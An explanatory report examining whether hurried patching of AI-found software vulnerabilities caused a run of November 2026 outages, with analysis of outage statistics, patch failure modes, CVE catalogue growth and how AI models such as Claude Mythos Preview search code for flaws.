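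In every version, the trouble starts with new network equipment, so the disagreement doesn't support the patching theory. L3Harris was replacing copper with fibre under a plan that it said was more than 70% complete, so the work was well under way before that week. None of the three connected it with a vulnerability, let alone one that AI had found. If there had been a security emergency, L3Harris would have had good reason to mention it, because responding to a threat to air traffic control would have been a better excuse than incompatible routers.

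Two details could still mislead someone looking for a patch in this case. L3Harris requested a software change that people would ordinarily call a patch, but it did so after the outage, to fix an incompatibility. The installation may also have been rushed, since it went ahead on a faulty line, but people rushed equipment into service long before AI was finding flaws.

### The banks, the NSA and the others

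On Monday 16 November, a "technical issue" at JPMorgan delayed online banking at several major American banks, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The bank later blamed a "software bug", which could have been present long before the outage. Microsoft had introduced its own defect in a fix, and it did no damage for months. If JPMorgan's bug had a similar history, an engineer checking only that Monday's changes would have missed it.

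A security patch may have caused JPMorgan's outage, since Brian Moynihan and Senator Warner's spokesperson both blamed patching for the banks' trouble. To confirm this, JPMorgan would have to say which release contained the bug and whether that release fixed a vulnerability. If the patch was already public, the bank could disclose both without helping an attacker.

The failure of the NSA's classified network on Tuesday 17 November is the strongest candidate for an outage caused by patching. Patching would fit the agency's account of scheduled maintenance, and both Hochstein's review and Warner's spokesperson point to it. This is unconfirmed, because the agency's explanation does not mention a patch. Even if a patch were confirmed, outsiders would struggle to learn whether an AI model had found the flaw, since the network is secret and the NSA finds many flaws by other means.

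Apple, United Airlines and Workday, whose software handles payroll and personnel records for large employers, also had outages during the run. Hochstein's review links none of them to patching, so they shouldn't be counted as confirmed cases, though patches could still have been involved.

| Outage | Duration and reach | Stated cause | Was a security patch the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | 23 hours 50 minutes; 74 countries | Microsoft: a latent Windows defect, exposed by reduced capacity, shifted Teams traffic and peak load | Unsupported by the stated cause |
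| Air traffic network, 13 November | About 4 hours 45 minutes; 17 of 22 en route centres | L3Harris: incompatible routers. FAA: a bad installation and a flawed fibre line | Unsupported by the stated cause |
| JPMorgan Chase and other banks, 16 November | Several major banks and the payment service Zelle | JPMorgan: a software bug | Possible |
| NSA, 17 November | A classified network | NSA: scheduled routine maintenance | Possible, and the strongest candidate |
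| Workday, United Airlines, Apple | Three separate organisations | Hochstein's review reports no patching work | Not confirmed |

The two outages with the fullest explanations support the patching theory least. This may be a coincidence, or an outage may be rated "possible" simply because the organisation has said very little about it. Microsoft's outage would also have been rated "possible" on 13 November, when the company had mentioned only an old upgrade and a recent network change.

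### Whether so many outages in six days is unusual

The list has seven outages, counting JPMorgan and the banks it affected as one. Customers of several banks had trouble that Monday, but they may all have been waiting for the same JPMorgan system. If so, only one system failed, and counting each bank separately would make the week look more unusual than it was.

Whether seven outages is a lot depends on how many happen in an ordinary week. If newsworthy failures at large organisations occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any week follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts. The rates below are invented, and only show how much the answer changes with the assumed rate.

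| Average number of newsworthy outages a week | Chance that a given week has seven or more | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 21% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 83% |

A run like November's would be very unlikely if outages averaged one a week, but at three a week, a year without such a run would be surprising. The real chances are somewhat higher than those in the table, because the table uses fixed calendar weeks, while people who notice a run can start counting from any day.

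The true average is hard to determine, but large outages are common. Microsoft had several in January 2026, months before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026) describes a long failure that ended on 23 January. It also mentions access problems with Teams and Outlook that week, a Copilot fault on 15 January and an outage of the Azure cloud service earlier in the month. On 31 August, a fault in the login system disrupted nearly every major Microsoft 365 service and took about two days to resolve fully, according to the software vendor Messageware. Messageware's *microsoft 365 down a maintenance bug not an attack* (2026) traces another outage that year to a bug in Microsoft's maintenance process. Including November's, Microsoft had at least seven outages in 2026, and these articles did not try to list them all.

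An outage monitor's weekly counts would give a much better estimate. Downdetector's research chief presumably knows such figures well, so the remark about a coincidence deserves more weight than most of the week's commentary, but a comparison with earlier weeks would be stronger evidence. That comparison would need some care, because monitors rely partly on user reports, and people who have just read about a national wave of outages are quicker to report a slow app.

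A deeper problem is that the list was drawn up after the outages, so its dates and organisations were chosen to fit them. Statisticians often illustrate this error with a man who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the tightest cluster of holes. The six-day count starts on 12 November because Microsoft had an outage that day, and the seven organisations include an airline, a spy agency and a maker of payroll software because those happened to have outages too. If a phone company, a hospital chain and a stock exchange had been hit instead, people would have listed those and found the list just as alarming.

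News coverage makes this worse. After Microsoft and the FAA had outages on consecutive days, editors were looking for more examples, and any further outage became a national story, even one that would normally have earned a paragraph in the trade press. Later outages could therefore be less serious than the first two and still make the list, and there is no comparable list for weeks when the press wasn't looking for outages.

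A fair test would start with someone choosing, say, 200 large organisations and a minimum severity before counting any outages. They would then count the outages in every week of the past three years and see where the week of 12 November ranks. A count far above the rest would suggest a common influence. That could be the rush to patch, shared suppliers, or the holiday shopping season, since many companies avoid changing their systems during the season and may crowd the work into the weeks before it.

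The same data could test the patching theory more directly. Organisations had been fixing AI-found flaws in bulk since the spring, so if this work regularly breaks things, outages should have become more frequent throughout 2026, with peaks in the days after large patch releases. A steady rise like this would be better evidence than one bad week, particularly since that week's two best-documented failures came from a July software change and a new router.

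## How hurried patching can break a working system

A patch can do what its author intended and still break the system it is installed on. Security patches often make a program stricter about the input it accepts. Another program, probably unknown to the patch's author, may have been sending it slightly malformed input for years, and that program stops working once the patched one rejects the input.

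Sometimes the vendor removes a function on purpose. Many organisations distribute Microsoft's patches with Windows Server Update Services, which used to show details of the error when it failed to synchronise. Microsoft removed those details to close a flaw that let attackers run their own code, and called the removal temporary. This left administrators with less help with failed updates in 2026, when they had far more flaws to fix. The flaw's CVE number dates from 2025, but ManageEngine's *Known issues in Microsoft Patches*, which reproduces Microsoft's notices, still listed the details as missing in November 2026.

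### What a short test misses

Microsoft's security updates of 10 November 2026 broke two commands that administrators use to enter a Windows licence key or connect a PC to their company's activation server, according to Loupia (2026), in *Microsoft corrige les erreurs d'activation de Windows*. Computers already activated stayed activated, so the fault mainly affected organisations setting up machines with automated scripts. Microsoft released emergency updates on 13 November. Administrators had to install the Windows 10 repair by hand, as WinFuture's *Out-of-Band-Update für Windows 10* (2026) explains.

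An organisation could have caught this fault in minutes by setting up one new machine with its usual script. Other faults from that autumn took longer to appear. After Microsoft's October updates, some servers running its SQL Server database stopped closing their connections to outside databases when a query finished. The unused connections pile up until the server slows down, so a server could pass an hour's test and still struggle after days of real work. Microsoft was still working on a fix on 18 November, five weeks after the updates came out, according to notices that ManageEngine reproduces. Restarting the database service helped for a while but could interrupt work in progress.

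The November patch for Windows Server 2025 could crash a server when certain network routes expired, according to KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* (2026). A test would reveal this only if a route expired during the test. WinFuture's *Windows Server 2025* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released an emergency fix by 26 November. The public explanations for the November outages don't mention any of these faults.

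Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that staff "don't always have time to fully test every update" because there are so many. He gave no figures, but the SQL Server fault shows the risk. A team under pressure will tend to drop the long tests first, and only those are likely to find a fault that builds up slowly.

### Finding the faulty change and undoing it

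If a team installs one change and the service fails ten minutes later, that change is the obvious suspect. If the team installs twenty changes in one night, it has to search for the cause. It can remove half of them, see whether the fault disappears, and keep halving the remaining suspects, which takes up to five rounds. Each round may mean another restart while customers wait. Halving also assumes that a single change is to blame. Sometimes a fault appears only when two particular changes are installed together, and twenty changes make 190 possible pairs.

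When an update breaks a system, engineers want to be able to roll back to the last version that worked. But rolling back a security patch restores the vulnerability, and by then attackers may have studied the patch. Some updates are also hard to reverse. If an update converts a database to a new format, the old program may be unable to read records that customers have created since.

The way Microsoft packages updates makes rollback even harder. Each cumulative Windows update includes the earlier fixes, so an administrator usually can't remove one fix and keep the rest. New updates can also carry old faults forward. ManageEngine lists the emergency updates that repaired activation among those with the SQL Server fault.

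Old systems make all of this worse. The people who wrote them may have retired, and the documentation may describe a version that no longer exists. Few have automated tests, so it is hard to check quickly whether a change has broken something. *FinTech Futures*' "More than 90% of UK's financial firms still rely on legacy tech" shows how common they are in finance. The software executive Amit Shah told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". When the software is old, there may be nobody left who could list the systems a patch would affect.

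### Restarts and spare capacity

Patching can also cause an outage even when the patch has no fault, because a server can't serve customers while it restarts. Suppose a company has 100 identical servers, each running at 75% of its capacity. Together they do the work of 75 fully loaded servers. If engineers take 15 offline for patching, the other 85 run at about 88%. If they take 30 offline, the other 70 would have to run at about 107% to keep up, so requests pile up and some fail.

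Requests slow down before load reaches 100%. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request takes is proportional to 1/(1 − load), so going from 75% to 88% load roughly doubles it. Programs that time out and resend their requests then add to the load.

A patient team can avoid this by restarting five servers at a time, so that the load on the others never goes above 79%. But if each batch takes half an hour, the job takes ten hours, compared with two hours for batches of 30. A team that believes attackers are already studying the patch has a strong reason to use bigger batches, and it may misjudge how much spare capacity it has. Microsoft's November outage began with some capacity already out of service, though the company has not said that patching was the reason.

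Vendors have tried to avoid restarts with "hotpatches", which change a program while it is running. The patch that could crash Windows Server 2025 was a hotpatch. Another, for Windows 11, caused application errors, and the temporary workaround required a restart, according to Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Hotpatch KB5132043 Triggers 0xC0000099 App Errors* (2026).

### More changes mean more chances to fail

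A second illustration shows the effect of volume. If each change independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure among n changes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 16% for 170 changes and about 77% for 1,461, roughly the number of flaws Microsoft fixed in its record October release. Haste also raises the risk of each change, and the last column of the table assumes that shortened testing doubles it. All the rates are invented.

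| Number of changes | Chance of at least one failure, at 0.1% each | Chance of at least one failure, at 0.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 170 | 16% | 29% |
| 1,461 | 77% | 95% |

The main objection is that nobody installs 1,461 separate changes, because Microsoft bundles hundreds of fixes into one update. The November release addressed 1,235 flaws across Microsoft's products, but *Windows 11 KB5132061 KB5131087 November 2026 Patch And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Nair, 2026) lists only two updates for Windows 11. They are for different versions, so a given PC would need just one. An organisation's count of changes may therefore be closer to the table's first row than its last.

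Given this objection, the 77% figure is not a sound estimate of anyone's real risk. The true risk probably still rises with the number of fixes, though much more slowly than the formula suggests. A package with hundreds of code changes has more places for a mistake than one with ten, and the vendor's tests of the whole package remove only some of that risk.

Bundling security fixes with other changes also makes it harder to tell what went wrong when an update breaks something. Microsoft's *November 11, 2025—KB5068861 (OS Builds 26200.7171 and 26100.7171)* (2025) describes a security update that included new versions of image search and other AI components, as well as changes to the software that installs updates. If an update like this causes a failure, the security fixes may not be responsible.

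### How often changes fail in practice

Some of the best measurements come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. The FCA (2021) studied how financial firms manage changes to their technology, using more than a million changes from 2019. Only 1.6% of them led to incidents, but that still meant 13,767 incidents, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. (The figures don't quite fit together, since 13,767 is less than 1.4% of a million, so the FCA presumably left some changes out of one calculation.)

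The average firm made about 35,000 changes that year, or 95 a day, according to FinTech Futures. If 1.6% of those changes caused incidents, the firm would have had about three incidents every two days. Most must have been minor, since British banks were not in constant trouble.

Technology changes caused 24% of the serious incidents that affected customers of British firms in 2019. If American banks in 2026 were similar, a reasonable starting estimate would be about a one in four chance that a technology change caused an unexplained outage, and a smaller chance that a security patch did. The surge in patching has probably raised both numbers, but nobody has published a comparable figure for 2026.

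The FCA also found that firms with fewer old systems made fewer emergency changes and that those changes succeeded more often, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. This fits the engineering argument, although firms that replace old systems may simply be better run. The finding also compares different firms, so it doesn't show how much riskier a rushed change is than an unhurried one at the same firm.

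DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, tracks the "change failure rate", which the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) defines as failed deployments divided by all deployments. In DORA's 2026 model, this rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). The model covers teams that use AI to develop software, so it provides little evidence about patches for flaws that AI has found. Still, a small rise in the rate can compound a rise in the number of changes. If a team makes twice as many changes while its rate goes from 5% to 6%, it has 2.4 times as many failures.

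Microsoft's notices describe security patches that caused problems, but they don't give the number of machines affected, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They do show that emergency repairs are not new. Microsoft's *Windows message center* (2026) announced one on 17 January, before the public knew of Claude Mythos. In November 2025, some companies had trouble installing that month's Windows 10 security update, and Microsoft had to release a repair then too, according to heise online's *Windows 10*. Microsoft fixed nearly 20 times as many flaws in November 2026 as it had a year earlier, according to a count by the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times, but nothing suggests that its updates caused 20 times as many problems.

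### CrowdStrike and staged rollout

The best-known faulty update from a security company is the one CrowdStrike released on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs inside the core of Windows to watch for attacks, and an error there can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sent Falcon small files that described new attack techniques rather than fixing vulnerabilities. The file sent that day made Falcon look for a 21st input value when the rest of the program supplied only 20. Falcon read past the end of the list and Windows crashed, then crashed again on restarting.

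CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but it sent content files to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. Patching teams in 2026 faced much the same choice between speed and caution. The usual safeguard is a staged rollout, which starts with a few machines. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that crashed and stopped when they failed, it would have disabled about 85,000 machines.

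Installing a security patch in stages leaves the last machines vulnerable while they wait. If a company patches 1% of its machines on Monday, 10% on Tuesday and the rest on Wednesday, about nine in ten stay exposed for two days. That schedule would also miss any fault that takes weeks to appear. Ivan Milenkovic's claim that not patching is now the greater risk is an argument for shorter stages, but even a one-hour stage would catch a fault that crashes machines immediately.

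### When frequent updates are safer

Many software engineers think that making smaller, more frequent updates reduces the risk. A small change is easier to test and undo, and a team that releases software every day gets plenty of practice. In the FCA's data, firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had a higher success rate than firms with long release cycles.

The engineer Subbu found in *Taming the Rate of Change* that incidents became less frequent during holidays, when people made fewer changes. This is compatible with the FCA's finding, because a lower failure rate per change can still produce more failures if there are enough additional changes. Suppose a company replaces 12 large releases a year, each with a 10% chance of failing, with 250 small ones that each have a 1% chance. Its expected number of failures rises from 1.2 a year to 2.5. The company may still be better off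 if the new failures last ten minutes instead of a day.

Frequent updates are safer only if the organisation has the tools and processes to handle them. Google Cloud (2025) reports that more changes lead to instability without strong automated testing, good version control and fast feedback. It also found that teams do better when their systems are loosely coupled, meaning that engineers can change one part without disturbing the others. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that only a small minority of teams made more changes while staying stable. CircleCI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells tools for testing and releasing software, but the FCA, which has no such interest, reached a similar one. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA found that no single measure was enough and that firms needed better governance, automation, testing and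 planning together.

Approval meetings may protect systems less than they appear to. FinTech Futures reports that review boards at British financial firms approved 93% of changes. Engineers may have submitted only sound changes, but the rate could also mean that the boards add delay without catching much. After every patch, a team could run an automated test on the actual system to check that customers can still log in and make a payment.

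A bank that installs other companies' software can't get all the benefits of small updates, because vendors such as Microsoft decide how many fixes go into each package. The bank can still patch a few machines at a time, keep enough spare servers for restarts and rehearse its rollback. Those precautions require several interchangeable machines. If an old payment system runs on a single live machine, the bank has to update the whole system at once.

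## What the vulnerability counts show

The patching explanation for the November outages assumes that organisations suddenly had far more flaws to fix. The CVE catalogue is the best public measure of how many flaws became known, and it supports that assumption. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset that the research group builds from the CVE Program's own records, gives these totals:

| Year | CVEs published | Change from the year before |
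|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,647 | +24% |
| 2023 | 28,312 | +15% |
| 2024 | 39,718 | +40% |
| 2025 | 47,801 | +20% |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | +129% |

Sources differ slightly on when the 2026 CVE total passed 100,000. The date usually given is 13 November, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported the milestone five days later. But Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the public tracker CVE.ICU had only 97,664 entries on the morning of the 14th, and Epoch AI's monthly totals suggest a date around the 19th. Counts differ even for finished years, though by less than 1%, probably because of withdrawn entries. For 2025, CVE.ICU has 48,150 and a count published by The Stack has 48,185.

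A much larger discrepancy appears in *AI Found 100,000 Software Flaws This Year*, where Faisal (2026) credits Wired with the claim that the 2026 total is double those of 2024 and 2025 combined. Those two years had 87,519 CVEs between them, so double would be about 175,000, but by 5 December the 2026 total was only 25% above the combined figure. The claim may have merged two true statements, that 2026 has more than double the total for 2025 and that it has more than 2024 and 2025 together. The headline also wrongly credits AI with all 100,000 flaws, because the catalogue includes every published flaw, however people found it.

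Forecasters kept underestimating the rise. In February FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted 43,757 CVEs for the year. In May, Gamblin (2026) raised the estimate to 65,632 in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. Trend Micro (2026) reported that FIRST's own mid-year forecast was about 66,000. In late September, when more than 67,000 had already been published, experts projected 96,000 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The actual total passed 96,000 within two months.

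### What a CVE count leaves out

Epoch AI dates each CVE by its publication, which may come months or years after someone found the flaw. In *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, Poleg describes such a count as measuring reporting activity rather than how insecure software is. The count rises when more people look for flaws, when more organisations can assign CVE numbers, or when those organisations file more readily.

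Many known flaws are missing from the CVE catalogue, including Anthropic's backlog of unreported candidates. Cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. VulnDB, a commercial database, lists more than 116,000 flaws without a CVE number, according to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026).

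For a bank, the most important flaws missing from the public total are probably those in software it wrote itself. A flaw in a bank's own payment program normally gets no number because there are no other users to warn. An AI model could find 500 flaws in that program and give the bank's engineers months of work without changing the public total.

The total can also exaggerate the work, since no organisation runs all the software in the catalogue and some entries aren't separate flaws. In 2025 the CVE Program published 48,175 entries while VulnDB tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities, and jericho.blog concludes from the difference that at least 4,000 entries, or about 8%, were not distinct flaws. Duplicates would now have to make up more than half of the catalogue's new entries to explain the whole increase in 2026, and there is no sign that they do.

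### Microsoft, Chrome and Oracle

The largest software makers had even steeper increases. Microsoft fixed 642 flaws in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, according to Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026 as It Did* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The Next Web gives 622, which may be an error or may come from counting a different set of products.

October's release had 1,461 fixes, more than the 1,247 in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI发现了互联网隐藏多年的漏洞，修复它们的人快忙不过来了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times story. October's count is about 14 times the monthly average for 2025. November's release had 1,235. Faisal gives a total of 3,554 for the two and a half months before Microsoft's outage, a period that includes three Patch Tuesdays. If the total counts only those releases, September's had about 860 fixes.

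Google used AI to find and fix 1,072 flaws in its Chrome browser in June, more than in the previous two years combined. One Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google had reported 401 of the 433. Chrome's director of engineering, Doug Turner, attributed the pace to better AI models and the money Google had spent on using them. Oracle, which sells databases and business software, included 309 fixes in its July 2025 update and 1,449 in its July 2026 update.

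Google's figures are better evidence of AI's effect than the catalogue total is, because Google knows which tools it used on its own code. But they are a poor measure of how much work its customers had to do, since all 433 fixes came in one update.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

A change in numbering habits accounts for nearly all the growth up to the end of April. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had begun requesting CVE numbers for old flaws that previously appeared only in its own list. VulnCheck was numbering flaws that no other organisation had claimed. Gamblin found that these two published 5,150 CVEs between January and April, up from 811 in the same months of 2025, an increase of 4,339. Epoch AI's total for all organisations rose by 4,323 over the same period, so the combined total for the others barely changed. Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1%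 of the CVEs published by then.

Numbering practices had already inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to issue its own CVE numbers, and it soon assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. Linux still makes up a large part of the catalogue. According to Antipov's *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (2026), about 5,000 CVEs from the first eight months of 2026 mention the Linux kernel, the core of the system.

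Changes in numbering habits do not explain the increase after April. Gamblin's revised forecast was based on the new numbering habits continuing, and put the total for May to November at about 39,200 CVEs. The catalogue gained 85,800, which was 46,600 more than predicted. GitHub and VulnCheck would have had to publish around five times as many CVEs as forecast for them to account for the difference, but Gamblin expected GitHub's contribution to level off once it had worked through its old entries.

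The severity scores also suggest that organisations haven't mainly been numbering minor old flaws. Whoever issues a CVE usually rates the flaw's severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10, where 7 or above counts as high or critical. In Epoch AI's data, the share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in 2026. It should have fallen if most of the new CVEs were for minor old flaws. The scores are an imperfect check because software makers often grade their own flaws, and their standards may have changed during the year.

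The timing of the increase fits AI in general better than it fits Claude Mythos alone. Epoch AI's monthly table shows a fall from 5,923 CVEs in March to 5,649 in April, although Epoch AI describes a large jump in new reports coinciding with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April. The steepest growth began in the summer. Poleg points out in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* that serious flaws among 20 major technology companies were already increasing in February. Some of that early increase could still come from Mythos, since Anthropic used it before announcing it.

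The disclosure rules would produce a delay until summer. If a finder reported a flaw in early April and the vendor used all 90 days, the flaw became public in early July. But by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and a version for security work, so the growth could reflect several companies' models.

Direct credits account for only a small part of the increase. By 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI reports that people using its models have found more than 1,300 flaws in open-source software since May.

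A rough count of the flaws AI may have found comes to about 8,000. It combines Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures with Chrome's fixes in June and the July update, Oracle's increase in July, and the amount by which Microsoft's July and autumn releases exceeded its 2025 average. The catalogue had grown by about 61,500 over the whole of 2025, so even if AI found all 8,000 and each had its own CVE, they would account for only 13% of the growth. AI's real share is probably much larger, because the count leaves out many months and thousands of other finders, but nobody has published credits for most of the remainder. The case for AI as the main cause rests on the timing, the large vendors' own figures and the weakness of the other explanations.

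One of those explanations is that there is more software. AI products are a new source of flaws, and Google tracked more than 1,500 in them during the first eight months of 2026, but that is under 3% of the CVEs published in that period. Developers also use AI to write code faster than people can check it, which must add some new flaws. But new code can't account for the old flaws. Gamblin mentions 271 "legacy bugs" that an Anthropic model found in Firefox, and the PHP flaw behind October's scramble had been in the code for more than a decade. AI-written code may matter more in small, recent projects.

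The number of organisations that can issue CVEs has also grown. More than 400 now cover particular products, but they have taken over some of this work from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program. MITRE's own output fell by 29% in the year to April. This transfer doesn't raise the total, although a company that can assign CVEs to flaws in its own products may report more of them.

### Google's comparison of AI-found and other flaws

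Google's team for studying attackers tried to establish whether AI finds different flaws as well as more of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries, so the team separated flaws that AI had "likely" found from the rest. It then applied its own risk ratings. Markovic and Antipov report these results:

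| | Likely found by AI | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own programs on someone else's machine over a network. It is among the worst things a flaw can allow, so the gap between 50% and 26% attracted most of the headlines. The risk ratings are less alarming, because AI-found flaws are barely more likely to be rated high risk, though they are much less likely to be rated low risk.

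Google attributes the difference largely to researchers pointing their AI tools at critical infrastructure and at the boundaries that keep ordinary users from gaining an administrator's powers (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). A human expert with the same assignment would also find more serious flaws than someone checking website plug-ins.

The way people assign credit may also widen the gap. A company selling an AI tool has more reason to announce that the tool found a dangerous flaw than that it found a trivial one. But Google's second group must include some flaws that AI found without anyone saying so, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

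High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Google links the increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors releasing many disclosures at once. The 350 made up only 3% of August's total. Epoch AI counted 7,045 flaws rated high or critical on the standard severity scale that month, 20 times Google's high-risk count. Google rates a flaw "high risk" only if attackers can exploit it reliably and on a wide scale without overcoming any major obstacle (Greig). A company that treats every high severity score as an emergency will therefore rush far more patches than one that follows Google's ratings.

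The two sources also differ on how fast the overall count rose. Google's monthly total roughly doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740, while Epoch AI's nearly tripled, from 4,275 to 12,252. Google may date a flaw by its first disclosure, which can come before its CVE. Google's eight-month total is within about 7% of Epoch AI's, so the choice of dates affects the growth rate much more than the eight-month total.

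### Whether the rate is still rising

Growth slowed sharply in the autumn. Epoch AI's monthly total rose by 26% in August, 22% in September and 14% in October, when it reached 17,001. In November it rose by 1%, to 17,223.

Part of that slowdown comes from the calendar. Organisations publish few CVEs at weekends, and November had one weekday fewer than October, as well as the Thanksgiving holiday. The number of CVEs published per weekday rose 6%, from about 773 to 820. The first days of December continued at roughly November's pace. A single flat month isn't much evidence of a lasting plateau, since in 2025 the total fell by 29% in November and then rose by 81% in December.

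A real plateau could mean that finders are running out of easy flaws, in which case the backlog should soon shrink. It could also mean that vendors and maintainers have reached the limit of what they can check and fix each month. Most flaws become public only around the time of a patch, so the catalogue could then level off while the number of unpublished flaws kept growing.

### The National Vulnerability Database

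A new CVE entry may contain little more than a number and a description. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. These details help a company find out whether it runs the vulnerable software.

The database's backlog began in early 2024, well before the surge of 2026, and exceeded 30,000 entries by April 2026, according to longform.social (2026), which reposted a CSO Online article. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

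On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to analyse every entry and give priority to the flaws most likely to cause widespread harm, including known exploited vulnerabilities and flaws in software that the federal government uses. Other entries still appear in the database, but NIST has set no date for adding their details. It also moved its backlog of entries from before March into an unscheduled category and invited users to email requests for analysis of particular flaws.

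That decision came before most of the year's growth. At their 2025 pace, the analysts could process about 3,500 entries a month, roughly a fifth of what arrived in November. NIST was planning automated systems to help. In the meantime, companies have to do more of the analysis themselves or buy it from firms such as VulnCheck.

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE had already supplied one. Administrators deciding whether a patch can wait are now more likely to rely on a score from the company that made the faulty software.

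## Tests and demonstrations of AI finding and fixing flaws

Tests of AI models give more direct evidence than the CVE catalogue, because the researchers know which model they used and often how many attempts failed.

### How a model searches code

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure for finding vulnerabilities with the model. Engineers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, such as a function that never checks the length of its input, and runs the program to test the guess. If nothing goes wrong, the model revises or drops the guess. If the program crashes, the model writes a report with steps to reproduce the crash.

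To save effort, the model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file of fixed constants gets a 1, and a file that handles raw data from the internet gets a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel on different files, starting with the highest-rated ones. Finally, another copy reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and worth attention.

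The older automatic method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing is cheap and raises few false alarms, but it works poorly on programs that need structured input. Such a program rejects most random files immediately, so the code that runs after that first check gets little testing. Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated security tools in 2025, ran into this problem with Java programs. Its *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* explains that the team added language models to its fuzzer because random changes could not produce the structured inputs needed to trigger the hard flaws.

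By reading the code of the video library FFmpeg, Mythos Preview found a flaw that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The flaw was not severe, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into an attack.

The security firm Forescout confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them new, in 90 hours of work with publicly available AI models, according to Antipov's *После PHP2Shell — Java4Shell* (2026). Forescout estimated that the same work would have taken about nine months without AI, though it did not run that comparison.

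### False alarms and inflated severity

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had tried older models such as GPT-4 on its code. Those models only read the code, and they raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits the improvement since then to better models and to software that lets a model run its own tests and discard suspected flaws it cannot reproduce.

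This works best for memory errors, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. A standard checking tool detects these errors automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real.

At the launch of Mythos Preview, one critic objected that the 244-page document describing its tests gave no false-alarm rate (flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*). Anthropic has since published figures, including one showing that outside firms judged 94% of the candidate vulnerabilities they reviewed to be real. But the firms review the most serious candidates first, so the rest may be less reliable. The 94% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

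Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questioned an earlier version of this rate because the ledger contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. But a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited one.

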